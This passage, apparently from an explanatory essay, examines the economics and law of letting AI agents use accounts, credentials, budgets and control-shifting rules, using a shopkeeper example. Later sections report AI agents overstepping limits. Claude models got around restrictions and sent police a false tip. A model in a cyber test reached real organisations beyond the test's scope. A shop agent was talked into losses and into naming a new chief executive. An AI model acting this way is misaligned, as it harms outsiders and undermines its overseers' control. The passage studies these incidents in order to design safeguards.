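"We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the judges wrote. They found that Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers, so they did not need to decide whose permission would have counted if it had. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) similarly says that the court asked who accessed the site instead of who had authorization. The judges also left room for contract and tort claims, and said in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring claims against customers instead, since the customer is now the one who "accesses" the site.

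Cooley notes that a company could still be liable if it had more control over its agent or if its servers contacted the website directly. If the shop's agent contacts the marketplace from rented computers, this ruling may give the agent's provider little protection. Providers now have a legal reason to route an agent's traffic through the customer's machine, whether or not that is safer.

Amazon has since relied more on contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. Meta had refused to remove Amazon from Muse. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message that an unauthorized AI agent was breaking the Conditions of Use they had agreed to.

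So the ruling took away one legal means of stopping agents, at least those built like Perplexity's, but it did not give customers a right to have their agents admitted. A platform can still block an agent if it can recognise it.

### The platform's case and the user's case

Platforms have good reasons to want control over agents. They detect fraud partly by looking for behaviour that doesn't seem human, and agents make that signal less useful. Software can also send far more requests than a person. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says the details go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them, but a platform cannot easily check this. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, and argues that they should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part.

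The Ninth Circuit was not persuaded that the Assistant endangered Amazon's security. Bristows' *Agentic AI* raises the question of whether the judges would have seen it differently had the hearing come after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Those agents were not shopping on anyone's behalf, so the incident reveals little about Comet, but it does make the general worry that agents endanger security harder to dismiss as speculation.

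In the user's favour, she is already allowed to take each of these steps by hand, and Perplexity argues that her agent inherits her permissions. An agent can compare sellers, summarise reviews and find substitutes much faster than she can, and she may have spent weeks teaching it what she wants. A platform that waits until she has taught the agent and then demands money for access is holding her up.

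A platform may also call a refusal a safety measure when it is protecting its income. Perplexity says that Amazon wants shoppers to keep seeing advertisements, while Amazon says it is worried that the shopping experience will get worse. Amazon also began placing its own AI assistant in the search bar in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Both motives may well be real, and nobody outside the company can tell from a refusal which mattered more.

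Giving users control helps them only if the controls work. Chen (2026) reports in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* that Perplexity faced a class action in November 2026 about whether Comet's setting for access to browsing history was effective. If such a setting fails, the provider's software determines access in practice, even though the user has the right to decide.

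The balance changes when an account contains other people's information. Zhang and Xu contrast the Amazon case with a dispute between WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, and Doubao, an AI assistant. An agent in a messaging account might summarise conversations, organise contacts and draft replies. That could save its user a lot of time, but her friends wrote those messages and never agreed to let the agent read them. They may also not be able to tell whether she or the agent wrote a reply.

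A user who lets an agent use her messaging account cannot give permission on behalf of the other people in her conversations. The messaging platform has a relationship with everyone in a conversation, which strengthens its claim to a veto, although it also has commercial interests. A shopping agent mostly affects the shopper and the shop, so the case for letting the shopper decide is stronger.

### How control changes the three parties' investment

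Zhang and Xu turn these arguments into a property-rights model with a user, an agent provider and a platform. Before they bargain, each makes an investment that no contract can cover. The user works out instructions and learns to monitor the agent, the provider adapts the agent to the platform, and the platform improves security and fraud prevention. The agent may also harm the platform and outsiders, for example by leaking data or overloading systems, and the provider can reduce this harm by investing more.

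The three then divide the gain by the Shapley value. Let *V* be what all three can achieve together after subtracting the harm. Let *v* with two letters be what a pair can achieve, so that *v*<sub>UA</sub> belongs to the user and the agent provider, *v*<sub>UP</sub> to the user and the platform, and *v*<sub>AP</sub> to the provider and the platform. Nobody can achieve anything alone. The shares are

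$$\begin{aligned}
\text{user:}&\quad \tfrac16\,(2V+v_{UA}+v_{UP}-2v_{AP})\\
\text{provider:}&\quad \tfrac16\,(2V+v_{UA}+v_{AP}-2v_{UP})\\
\text{platform:}&\quad \tfrac16\,(2V+v_{UP}+v_{AP}-2v_{UA})
\end{aligned}$$

Under platform control, the platform can block the agent if talks fail, so *v*<sub>UA</sub> is zero. User control gives the user a protected right to keep using the agent, which makes *v*<sub>UA</sub> positive.

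Suppose full cooperation is worth 90 (all figures here are invented). The user and the platform can achieve 30 without the agent, because the user can still shop by hand. The provider and the platform can achieve 12 without the user, perhaps by building an assistant into the site. The table shows what happens if the user and the provider can achieve 36 without the platform's cooperation.

| Who controls the agent's access | User and provider without the platform | User's share | Provider's share | Platform's share |
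|---|---|---|---|---|
| The platform | 0 | 31 | 22 | 37 |
| The user | 36 | 37 | 28 | 25 |

The total is 90 either way, so at this stage control only moves 12 from the platform to the other two. Control affects investment earlier. Suppose an hour of the provider's work would raise *V* by 3 and *v*<sub>UA</sub> by 1.2, and would cost the provider 1.1. The three together would gain a net 1.9. Under platform control, the provider would gain only 2 × 3/6 = 1, so it would not do the work. Under user control, it would gain another 1.2/6 = 0.2, bringing its gain to 1.2, slightly more than its cost.

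Suppose instead that the hour would prevent 3 of harm and do nothing else. The provider would gain 1 under either arrangement, so it would not prevent the harm in either case. User control can encourage a provider to build a more capable agent without giving it enough reason to build a safer one.

The model probably understates this problem, because it subtracts all the harm from what the three parties divide. A WeChat user's friends take no part in the bargaining. If they suffered all the harm, and no law made anyone compensate them, the provider would gain nothing by preventing it.

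The model also understates the case for giving the platform a veto. Like the 1986 model, it assumes that the parties always reach a deal, but much of the reason for a veto is that the platform can use it to keep a dangerous agent out altogether.

### Certified delegation

Zhang and Xu propose "certified delegation," in which control over an agent's use of an account depends on a test. If the agent's expected harm is below a published limit, the user has the right to use it, and the platform may not refuse it merely because it is software. If the agent fails the test, the platform keeps its veto.

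An agent would qualify for certification only if its provider could prove that the user had explicitly authorised it and could withdraw that permission. The provider would also have to prove that the agent collects no more data than its task needs, limits how many requests it sends, and keeps logs that somebody can check later. The provider would need a plan for stolen passwords and similar incidents. Certification would also depend on the task, so an agent allowed to compare products could not automatically pay for them, and one allowed to summarise messages could not automatically send any.

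They simulate the scheme, assuming that the harm is 0.15/(1 + 2*i*), where *i* is the provider's investment. A limit of 0.0305 then requires *i* to be at least 1.96. They chose the numbers to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from any real platform.

| | Best possible | Platform control | User control | Certified delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net benefit to everyone | 10.90 | 8.78 | 8.99 | 9.86 |
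| Loss compared with the best possible | – | 19.5% | 17.5% | 9.5% |

These figures leave out the cost of certification, and if that cost exceeded 0.87, certified delegation would lose its lead over user control. Certified delegation beats both alternatives only when the limit is between 0.022 and 0.047. A looser limit changes little, while a stricter one makes the provider spend too much. Other figures in the same simulation are less reliable. For example, the harm formula gives 0.0305 at the best limit, but the reported harm is 0.020.

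Moving control from the platform to the user reduces the loss by only 2 percentage points, and certification reduces it by another 8. Most of the improvement therefore comes from making the provider invest more. The model treats the provider's investment in usefulness and safety as a single number, so a safety test also forces the provider to build a more useful agent. A real test might lead only to better logs. Even in the simulation, the provider would not choose to meet the best limit without help such as a subsidy or lower access fees.

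The possible harm is also at most 0.15, against a net benefit of about 9, so these results can hardly test the argument that agents are dangerous. In a separate exercise, Zhang and Xu raise the baseline risk to 0.5 and assume that under user control only 15 percent of the provider's investment goes into security. User control then does better in about 54 percent of the cases they compare, and platform control in about 46 percent. This split depends heavily on the added assumption about security.

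They also run the model with figures meant to resemble the two disputes. In the shopping case, scaled to an assumed $50 billion a year, user control is worth $0.52 billion more than platform control, and certification adds $2.8 billion. In the messaging case, scaled to $30 billion, user control is worth only $0.07 billion more, and certification adds $1.05 billion. The gap between user and platform control is smaller for messaging, as one would expect, because the agent contributes less to a messaging service and the platform contributes more. But reducing harm accounts for only $0.05 billion of the benefit in each case. Anyone who thinks private conversations deserve much more protection than shopping lists would reject both that figure and the ranking that depends on it.

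In all 14 variations of the model, the provider invests less under platform control, and certification does best in 13. The first result follows fairly directly from how property-rights models work. The second deserves less confidence until someone separates investment in safety from investment in a better product.

### Who sets the standard and who fills its gaps

A certifier would have a lot of power over how the parties divide the gain. In the example with a total of 90, certification would raise the provider's share from 22 to 28, so the provider would pay up to 6 for it if the work needed to qualify had no other benefit. The platform would lose 12, but if it ran the test, it could avoid that loss by adding requirements that cost the provider slightly more than 6. The user would also gain 6 from certification and could help to pay, but thousands of separate customers would find that hard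 to organise.

However, a platform knows its own weaknesses best and can test agents quickly. A government agency would have less reason to favour the platform's products, but agents might change faster than it could revise its rules. Where the platform competes with agent providers, as Amazon does with its own assistant, Zhang and Xu lean towards independent auditors under public supervision. They would accept testing by the platform for low-risk uses. Independent auditors might still become too friendly with the providers whose agents they test, and an expensive test would favour large providers over new ones.

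Test results are also sometimes wrong. A certifier that demands a larger margin to be more certain an agent is safe lets in fewer dangerous agents but keeps out more that would have been harmless. Zhang and Xu therefore want appeals for rejected agents and continued monitoring of those that pass.

No standard can cover every use of an account, for the same reasons that no contract can cover every situation. Suppose a certified shopping agent starts combining orders from thousands of customers to demand discounts from sellers. The standard covers searching and paying, but nobody writing it anticipated combined orders. The agent has broken no rule, and the platform cannot point to a security problem, yet the practice could change how the marketplace works.

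Zhang and Xu would let a platform suspend an agent for documented breaches, and temporarily in an emergency, as long as it recorded its reasons and the provider could appeal. They would also revise the standard regularly and after serious incidents. These rules help with breaches and emergencies, but the combined orders are neither. The user holds the residual right until the next revision if certified agents may do anything the standard does not forbid, but the platform holds it if they may do only what the standard lists.

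It seems reasonable to set different defaults for different accounts. By default, an agent could go ahead with new uses that mostly affect the account holder and that she can undo, such as comparing products or drafting a listing. It should get approval before reading or sending messages, because once a stranger has seen a private conversation, nobody can undo that. The combined orders are harder to classify, since each purchase is harmless but all of them together may hurt the sellers.

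The speed of appeals matters too. If a marketplace suspends the shop's agent in early December and the appeal takes two months, the shopkeeper will miss her Christmas sales even if she wins. The platform would have controlled the account when she most needed it, without having the right to do so. A short deadline for restoring access, or compensation for a wrongful suspension, would make her right more valuable.

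Certified delegation is only a proposal, so the shopkeeper should get the marketplace's written permission before she spends much time adapting an agent to that marketplace. The best arrangement would be an official connection that uses an access token, because the token can limit what the agent may do and she can cancel it. If the marketplace refuses, she can have the agent write product descriptions and work out prices in her own files, then post them herself. This is slower, but most of what she teaches the agent would still be useful in another marketplace.

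## Granting credentials without giving away more than intended

Once the marketplace has agreed to admit the agent, the shopkeeper has to decide what its credential should let it do. Suppose she wants the agent to keep her stock counts up to date, but the only credential available also lets it issue refunds, message buyers and change the bank account that receives her takings. If she grants it, she still has the right to decide about refunds, but the agent can issue one before she knows there is anything to decide.

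Her instructions mention only stock, so they leave every other use of the key unspecified, and in practice whoever holds the key decides those uses. A key that opens more than the task needs therefore gives its holder residual control that no contract has transferred.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the board may follow the top executives, who often approve whatever the divisions propose. The gap comes from information, because a boss who can overrule a subordinate usually won't if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same thing.

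In their model, a principal hires an agent to look for a project. The possible projects look identical at first, and some are bad enough that neither party would choose one blindly. The principal learns the value of every project with probability *E*, and the agent with probability *e*. Each chooses how hard to look, and looking harder is more burdensome. An informed principal picks her favourite project. An uninformed principal accepts the agent's proposal because she expects it to be better than no project.

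Let *B* be the value of the principal's favourite project to her, and *b* the value of the agent's favourite to the agent. The agent's favourite is worth α*B* to the principal on average, and hers is worth β*b* to the agent, so α and β measure how well their interests match. The costs of looking are *g*<sub>P</sub> and *g*<sub>A</sub>. The payoffs are

$$u_P=EB+(1-E)\,e\,\alpha B-g_P(E),\qquad u_A=E\beta b+(1-E)\,e\,b-g_A(e)$$

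The agent effectively decides when it is informed and the principal is not, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. The table shows two cases for the shopkeeper, with an agent that is informed 80 percent of the time.

| | She is informed 30% of the time | She is informed 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| She decides | 30% | 90% |
| The agent effectively decides | 56% | 8% |
| Neither is informed and nothing happens | 14% | 2% |

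These figures assume that the agent has to propose a project and wait. If its credential lets it act at once, and the shopkeeper cannot undo the result, the agent gets its way whenever it is informed, which is 80 percent of the time in both columns. Even a shopkeeper who is informed 90 percent of the time then decides only 18 percent of the time. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this happens when the principal gives up formal authority. The shopkeeper can give it up unintentionally by granting such a credential.

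Suppose the principal's favourite project is worth $100 to her and the agent's favourite is worth $60 to her on average. If she is informed 30 percent of the time and the agent 80 percent, she can expect $63.60 when the agent needs her approval and $54 when the agent does not, before subtracting her cost of getting informed. The $9.60 difference comes entirely from the 24 percent of cases in which both are informed, because who makes the final decision matters only in those cases.

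The model also assumes that the agent's favourite project never harms the principal, which is a strong assumption for an AI agent. Aghion and Tirole consider the case where one of the projects would lose her money. An uninformed principal can then refuse to approve anything until the agent has ruled that project out, provided she can check the evidence. Even if the shopkeeper doesn't know which supplier is best, she can insist on evidence that an order is returnable before she approves it.

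She could also let the agent act first and overrule the decision later, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. If taking down a listing costs her $20, she will leave it up when her own choice would have earned only $10 more, but replace it when her choice would have earned $50 more. This gives the agent more freedom than prior approval does, but she can't undo the disclosure of a customer list once it has left the shop.

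### Whether oversight makes an agent try less

More oversight has a hidden cost in the model. An agent that expects to be overruled gains little from looking for good projects, so it chooses its effort according to

$$(1-E)\,b=g_A'(e)$$

The left side shrinks as the principal becomes better informed. The 8 percent in the table therefore assumes that the agent keeps trying just as hard, which the model does not predict. If the cost of looking rises with the square of effort, *e* would fall from 0.8 to about 0.11, and the agent would effectively decide only about 1 percent of the time.

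This can make extra oversight lose money even when it is cheap. Suppose the shopkeeper could raise *E* from 0.3 to 0.5 by spending another $5 of her time. If the agent's effort stayed the same, her expected gain would rise from $63.60 to $74. If its effort fell to about 0.57, as the model predicts, her gain would rise only to $67.14, an increase of $3.54 for the $5 she spent. Aghion and Tirole accordingly find that a boss who is overloaded or has to decide quickly can get more initiative from subordinates.

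The effect reverses when both sides know in advance what counts as wrong. More tax inspections make people more honest, and more audits discourage managers from embezzling. Checking whether the agent has sold anything below cost is this kind of oversight, because the shopkeeper has forbidden such sales. Second-guessing the agent's choice of supplier is closer to the case in the model.

Software probably wouldn't become discouraged in this way. An agent built on a language model has no obvious private benefit to lose, and how thoroughly it searches depends mainly on its training and how much computing power it gets. For a single shop, $74 is therefore probably a better estimate than $67.14. But the agent's behaviour could change if its provider used her rejections as training data, because a later version might learn to suggest only what shopkeepers readily approve. The provider's engineers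 also respond to incentives, and may put less work into an agent whose ideas she keeps rejecting.

The bigger problem may be the shopkeeper's own effort. In the model, she looks until

$$(1-\alpha e)\,B=g_P'(E)$$

With the figures above, the left side is $52. If the agent were informed 95 percent of the time and its favourite projects were worth $90 to her, the left side would be only $14.50. It makes sense for her to check a better agent less, which gives the agent more real authority. But α is only her estimate, and if she thinks the agent's aims are closer to hers than they are, she will check too little and be slow to discover the mistake.

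The shopkeeper may not get much help from the provider. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate gains from making the boss's checking easier only if β is greater than *e*. A well-informed subordinate whose interests differ from the boss's does better by keeping quiet. The shopkeeper should therefore try to get activity records directly from the marketplace and the cloud host, so she doesn't have to rely on what the provider or its agent reports.

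### Access as a source of power

Access can also give people more bargaining power over time. Rajan and Zingales (1998), in *Power in a Theory of the Firm*, argue that a firm can motivate people by controlling who gets to work with its critical resources, and that this may work better than making them owners. People with access cannot sell the resource, but those who specialise in working with it become hard to replace and can then bargain for more.

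"Power in a Theory of the Firm" gives two reasons why access may be better than ownership. The power that access brings depends more on making the right investment, whereas an owner has some power just from holding the asset. Ownership can also discourage people from specialising.

To see how, suppose that the agent provider and the shopkeeper can earn 120 together using the workspace, and that its owner could sell it for 80 if they fell out. The provider can spend 10 on adapting it to kitchenware, which raises their joint earnings to 160 but lowers the resale value to 50. They split the gain over their fallbacks equally, and whoever does not own the workspace has a fallback of zero. (All these figures are invented.)

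| Who owns the workspace | Provider gets without adapting | Provider gets after adapting | Gain | Worth the cost of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | 100 | 105 | 5 | No |
| The shopkeeper, who gives the provider access | 20 | 55 | 35 | Yes |

If the provider were the owner, specialising would weaken its own fallback. With access alone, it has no such fallback to protect, and adapting the workspace weakens the shopkeeper's fallback.

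The same numbers are a reason for the shopkeeper to be a little cautious. After a year with her order records, the provider's agent may know her trade well. She can cancel its access in a minute, but replacing what it has learned could take months. The provider can use that delay to ask for a higher fee, even though it owns nothing. Rajan and Zingales write about people, but an agent does not bargain for itself, so the power goes to its provider. Dividing her records between two providers would make it easier to leave either one, but each would learn less and have less reason to specialise.

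### How delegated access works

The crudest way to let an agent into an account is to give it the password, which lets it do almost anything the owner can. Many online services offer a narrower method based on a standard called OAuth 2.0. It usually works like this:

1. The agent's software sends the shopkeeper to the marketplace's own website, with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. She signs in there and approves the list, so the agent never sees her password.
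3. The marketplace gives the software an access token, a string of characters that stands for those permissions.
4. The software presents the token with every request, and the marketplace refuses any request that the token does not cover.

Each permission on the list is a scope, such as "read orders" or "edit listings". The marketplace decides which scopes exist. If it offers only one scope for everything to do with orders, the shopkeeper cannot let the agent read orders without also letting it refund them.

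Access tokens usually expire, often within an hour, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen one. The software may also hold a longer-lasting refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens without needing her approval again. When she revokes access, the marketplace stops accepting the refresh token. But some services check access tokens without contacting the system that issued them, so an existing token may keep working until it expires. If that takes an hour, an agent that sends a message every two seconds could send another 1,800.

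The agent should also have its own identity. If it signs in as the shopkeeper, the marketplace's records will show that she issued every refund, and she may have to change her password to revoke its access. With separate identities, she can see which of her agents did what and cut off just one. Zhang and Xu describe delegation as "identity-preserving", meaning that the agent acts as her representative and does not become a new account holder. This is compatible with giving the agent its own identity if the records name both the agent and the person it acts for.

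Identity becomes harder to track when an agent passes work on. The shop's agent might use one sub-agent to crop photographs and another to translate descriptions. If it gives them its own token, the photo cropper can issue refunds too, and the records won't show which agent issued one. Token exchange, an OAuth extension published in 2020, lets the main agent trade its token for a new one made for the sub-agent. The service that issues the new token determines whether it names both the shopkeeper and the sub-agent acting for her, and whether it carries fewer permissions. A sub-agent's token should never outlast the main agent's, and revoking the main agent's access should also end the sub-agent's.

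The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains OAuth, published security guidance in January 2025 that recommends giving each token only the permissions it needs. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, builds on OAuth, and its 2025 specification forbids a tool's server from passing the token it receives to another service. Rules specific to agents are less settled. In the United States, the proposed AI AGENT Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify standards for authentication between agents and online platforms, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. For now, the shopkeeper depends largely on what each service offers.

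### What a scope cannot express

A scope specifies an action, but the shopkeeper usually cares about the reason for it. "Read customers" allows looking up an address to replace a broken pan, and also copying the whole customer list for another retailer. "Send messages" allows an honest reply, a misleading one and a fifth reminder. The marketplace can check whether a token allows a message, but not whether the shopkeeper would have wanted it sent.

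Permissions that are harmless separately can also be risky together. An agent that can read customer records and send email can email those records to anyone. A small shop is unlikely to have time to check every such combination.

More detailed permissions help with things a computer can check, such as the payee or the amount of a payment. But like longer contracts, they still have gaps. The table lists suggested narrow permissions for the shop's five assets and what each would still leave to the agent.

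| Asset | What to let the agent do | What that still leaves to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace account | Read orders and write draft listings, which she publishes | How flattering a description to write |
| Payment card | Fill in orders from named suppliers, which she approves | Which pans to recommend, and how many |
| Access keys | Use a separate key for each service, issued in the agent's name | What to copy from one service to another |
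| Rented computing power | Run programs from an approved list | When to run them, and on what data |
| Customer list | Look up one customer at a time, by order number | Whether to keep what it has looked up |

Approving every listing and order uses up the time the agent was supposed to save. She might relax the first two limits once she has seen enough good drafts, but keep the limit on the customer list because a mistake there could be permanent.

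### Two cases of unintended use

Access can be valid without a secret key. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that the company's Claude models took on real websites. It groups them into four kinds: running commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Most of these bypassed a restriction, so better-chosen scopes would have prevented them only if the systems enforced those scopes properly. The forms are closest to the shopkeeper's problem, because a model may need no special access to fill one in.

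On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports. Its task was to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The police had put the form online for the public, and Anthropic had given the model a way to use web pages, but neither wanted an invented tip. Permission to "fill in forms" would have allowed the tip, while a ban on all forms would also have ruled out many harmless tasks.

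The instruction left almost as much open as "raise profit". A Korean summary of the findings, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), explains that Anthropic thinks clearly stating the target, the permitted actions and the network limits might have prevented some failures. But Anthropic also expects vague tasks to come up every day in ordinary use, so it relies on training and automatic filters too. In most of the cases, a model that could not finish its task as instructed looked for another way when it should have stopped. A shopkeeper's instructions should therefore also tell the agent what to do when it gets stuck.

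Anthropic judges that the cases had minimal real-world impact, and it notified every government agency involved. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company did not report how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or what share of runs went wrong, so it is harder to say how often such cases occur. A review that began in July uncovered most of the cases, and the false tip became public only on 9 October, twelve weeks after the model sent it. A right to revoke access is of limited use if its holder learns of a reason to use it so late.

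Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a second case, a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It deliberately gave the model internet access, as it usually did in such tests. The testers meant the model to attack only the simulated network, but this access reached much further. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

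That rate of about one in five comes from a hacking exercise with the model's usual cyber safeguards switched off, so it doesn't show how often a shop's agent would misbehave. Both organisations responded by reducing what their models could reach. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. Rijo notes that Anthropic says the tools blocked every case it described.

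The shopkeeper's agent needs the internet to do its job, but she can restrict it to the marketplace and her suppliers' sites, and submit any forms on other sites herself.

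## Setting budgets and compute limits and deciding when control reverts

An agent whose narrow scopes let it reach only the marketplace and a few suppliers can still spend far too much there, so the shopkeeper also has to decide how much money and computing power the agent may use, and when to take decisions back from it.

It makes sense to budget money and computing power together, because an agent can use either to get the other. An agent with a payment card can rent more computers, and an agent with rented computers can earn money by running programs for strangers, so an agent limited in only one can get around the limit. Both are also useful for almost any purpose, so limiting the amount doesn't determine how the agent uses it. With $500, the agent could buy frying pans, advertise them or start selling garden furniture.

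### Limits on each purchase and on the total

Suppose the card lets the agent spend at most $50 per purchase. The agent could still spend $10,000 in a day by making 200 purchases. A daily limit of $500 would stop it after ten $50 purchases. A per-purchase limit protects a human cardholder fairly well because few people buy 200 things in a day, but software can place that many orders in minutes.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) offers both kinds of limit. It is a set of technical rules that lets an agent prove to sellers and payment firms what its user has authorised. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that develops login standards, is drawing on AP2 and a Mastercard system to write common standards for agents that make payments.

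Under AP2, the user signs a spending mandate, a digital record of the conditions a payment must meet. In AP2's *Payment Mandate*, an "amount range" limits each payment and a "budget" limits the total. The mandate can also list permitted payees and set an expiry time. To apply the budget, someone has to keep a running total of what the agent has spent.

The budget is a total for the whole life of the mandate. To get a daily limit of $500, the shopkeeper could sign a new $500 mandate each morning that expires at night. A weekly mandate for $3,500 would save her six signatures, but the agent could spend the full amount on Monday. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends the shortest expiry that gives the agent time to finish its task. It also requires ordinary program code, instead of a language model, to check each payment, so the agent cannot persuade the checker to allow a payment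 over the limit.

A mandate can also narrow the purpose by listing the products the agent may buy. This works for reordering a particular pan, but less well for anything hard to describe. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. A computer can easily check the price, but the agent has to judge what counts as close.

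In AP2's *Flow Examples*, the user approves the conditions, and the agent then completes the purchase without her. A seller that is unsure what she wants can still send the purchase back for her approval. A seller that fears a dispute has some reason to do this, but one that is glad to fill a large order has much less reason, so the shopkeeper should not rely on sellers to check.

### Control that depends on results

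A budget limits the loss, but the agent may waste the whole budget before anyone steps in. The shopkeeper could instead let the agent decide while results are good and take over when they turn bad. In *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, Aghion and Bolton (1992) study control in contracts between a wealthy investor and an entrepreneur who has no money. The investor cares only about money, while the entrepreneur also gets a private benefit from the project, such as the satisfaction of running her own company.

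Suppose a business needs an investment of 75. Later, it is equally likely to be in a good or a bad state, and somebody has to decide whether to continue or close it.

| | Good state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Cash if it continues | 85 | 20 |
| Entrepreneur's private benefit if it continues | 30 | 30 |
| Cash if it closes | 90 | 80 |

Together, the two do best by continuing in the good state, which is worth 115 compared with 90 for closing, and closing in the bad state, which is worth 80 compared with 50 for continuing. Assume that the investor receives all the cash and that the entrepreneur cannot transfer her private benefit. The next table compares three ways to assign control, before subtracting the outlay and without any later bargaining.

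| Who decides | Good state | Bad state | Investor's expected cash | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The entrepreneur | Continue | Continue | 52.5 | 82.5 |
| The investor | Close | Close | 85 | 85 |
| The entrepreneur in the good state, the investor in the bad state | Continue | Close | 82.5 | 97.5 |

An investor who always has control closes the business even in the good state, because closing it gains 5 in cash, although the entrepreneur loses 30 in benefit. The entrepreneur would pay the investor 5 to keep it open, but she has no money.

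If the entrepreneur always decides, she cannot start the business, because the investor expects to recover only 52.5. In the bad state, the investor could pay her 30 to close and keep the other 50, but that raises the expected cash to 67.5 at best, still less than 75.

Shifting control solves both problems. The investor expects 82.5, which covers the outlay, and the business continues only when it should. But an investor without competitors might still insist on full control, which brings in 85.

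The result also depends on how the entrepreneur and investor divide the cash. If the contract gave the entrepreneur a tenth of it, she could use part of her share to persuade a controlling investor to continue in the good state, and the investor would still expect at least 76.5. *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting* (Vauhkonen, 2002) also shows that Aghion and Bolton's main result about shifting control needs an additional condition. Shifting control is therefore only one solution, but it avoids last-minute bargaining.

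It requires a signal of the state that both sides can check. If the signal is right 90 percent of the time and nobody bargains, the expected total falls from 97.5 to 94.75. The investor needs the signal to be right about 73 percent of the time to recover the 75.

### How venture capitalists take control and give it back

Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) compared this theory with the contracts that venture capitalists, who invest in young companies, sign. They examined 213 investments that 14 venture capital firms made in 119 American companies between 1986 and 1999.

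In 18 percent of these financing rounds, investors would gain control of the board if the company did badly. Voting control could also change hands in 18 percent of all rounds and 25 percent of first rounds. One contract gave investors voting control if earnings fell below an agreed amount. Another gave investors a board majority if the company failed to hire a chief executive within nine months.

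About 73 percent of the rounds included some condition on money or control, or about 53 percent excluding conditions that depended only on the founder staying. In almost 15 percent of the rounds, the investors held back part of the money until the company met a target or took an agreed step. In two rounds, they paid only 5 percent of the money at the start.

The contracts also had rules for giving control back. In 95 percent of the rounds, the investors would lose their special rights if the company sold shares to the public on good enough terms. Typically, the share price had to be at least three times what the investors had paid.

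Kaplan and Stromberg conclude that the contracts broadly support Aghion and Bolton, but formal shifts of control affected only a minority of rounds. In 61 percent of rounds, neither side had a board majority. Kaplan and Stromberg count this as similar to shifting control because outside directors may side with the investors when a company does badly. That is plausible, but the contracts do not record how those directors voted. The study also did not measure whether shifting control made companies perform better.

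The investors had more control when they knew less about a company or its founder. They were almost 30 percent more likely to have voting control in companies without revenue, and 20 percent less likely when the founder had built a successful company before. The shopkeeper might similarly give a new agent a small budget and increase it once the agent has a track record.

Her position also resembles the investor's in that she puts up the money, while a provider that charges by the hour for the agent's work gains from continuing even an advertising campaign that loses money. Unlike the entrepreneur, the provider may have enough cash to compensate her. But the agent could spend the whole day's budget before they began negotiating, so it helps to agree in advance on when control will shift.

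### A model that ran a shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a Claude model that ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Its instructions included an open-ended goal (to make a profit), a limited starting balance, and a warning that it would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero.

The shop lost money. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others made similar requests, and the agent bought many metal cubes and sold them at a loss. That purchase caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. The agent also offered discounts to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. It announced a plan to end the discounts but resumed them within days.

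The starting balance limited how much the agent could lose, but a bankruptcy rule takes effect only when the money is gone. A rule that returned pricing to a person after the second sale below cost would have taken effect much sooner.

The follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), reports on a second phase with newer models. The agent could not pay suppliers itself, so it had to check with a person before each purchase. Its instructions also required it to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weeks with a loss became rare. Several things changed at once, so it is hard to say how much each helped, but Anthropic counts the required procedures among the most effective changes.

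Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to supervise the first. The supervisor refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, while refunds tripled. Anthropic thinks the agents shared so many weaknesses because both ran on the same underlying model. If control passes from one agent to another, it therefore matters whether the second would make the same mistakes.

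One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The onions would have cost about $260, so a daily limit of $500 would not have prevented the deal.

On another occasion, an employee persuaded the shop's agent to announce a colleague as the new chief executive, and the people running the project had to take control back. An agent should therefore have no say in who receives control when it reverts.

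These models were much weaker than current ones, and many of the customers were trying to trick them. A better model might avoid the mistakes with the cubes and the onions, but the shopkeeper would still need a way to find out whether hers was making a different one.

### Choosing the signals for a shop

The table suggests four events that could return decisions to the shopkeeper. The thresholds are only illustrations.

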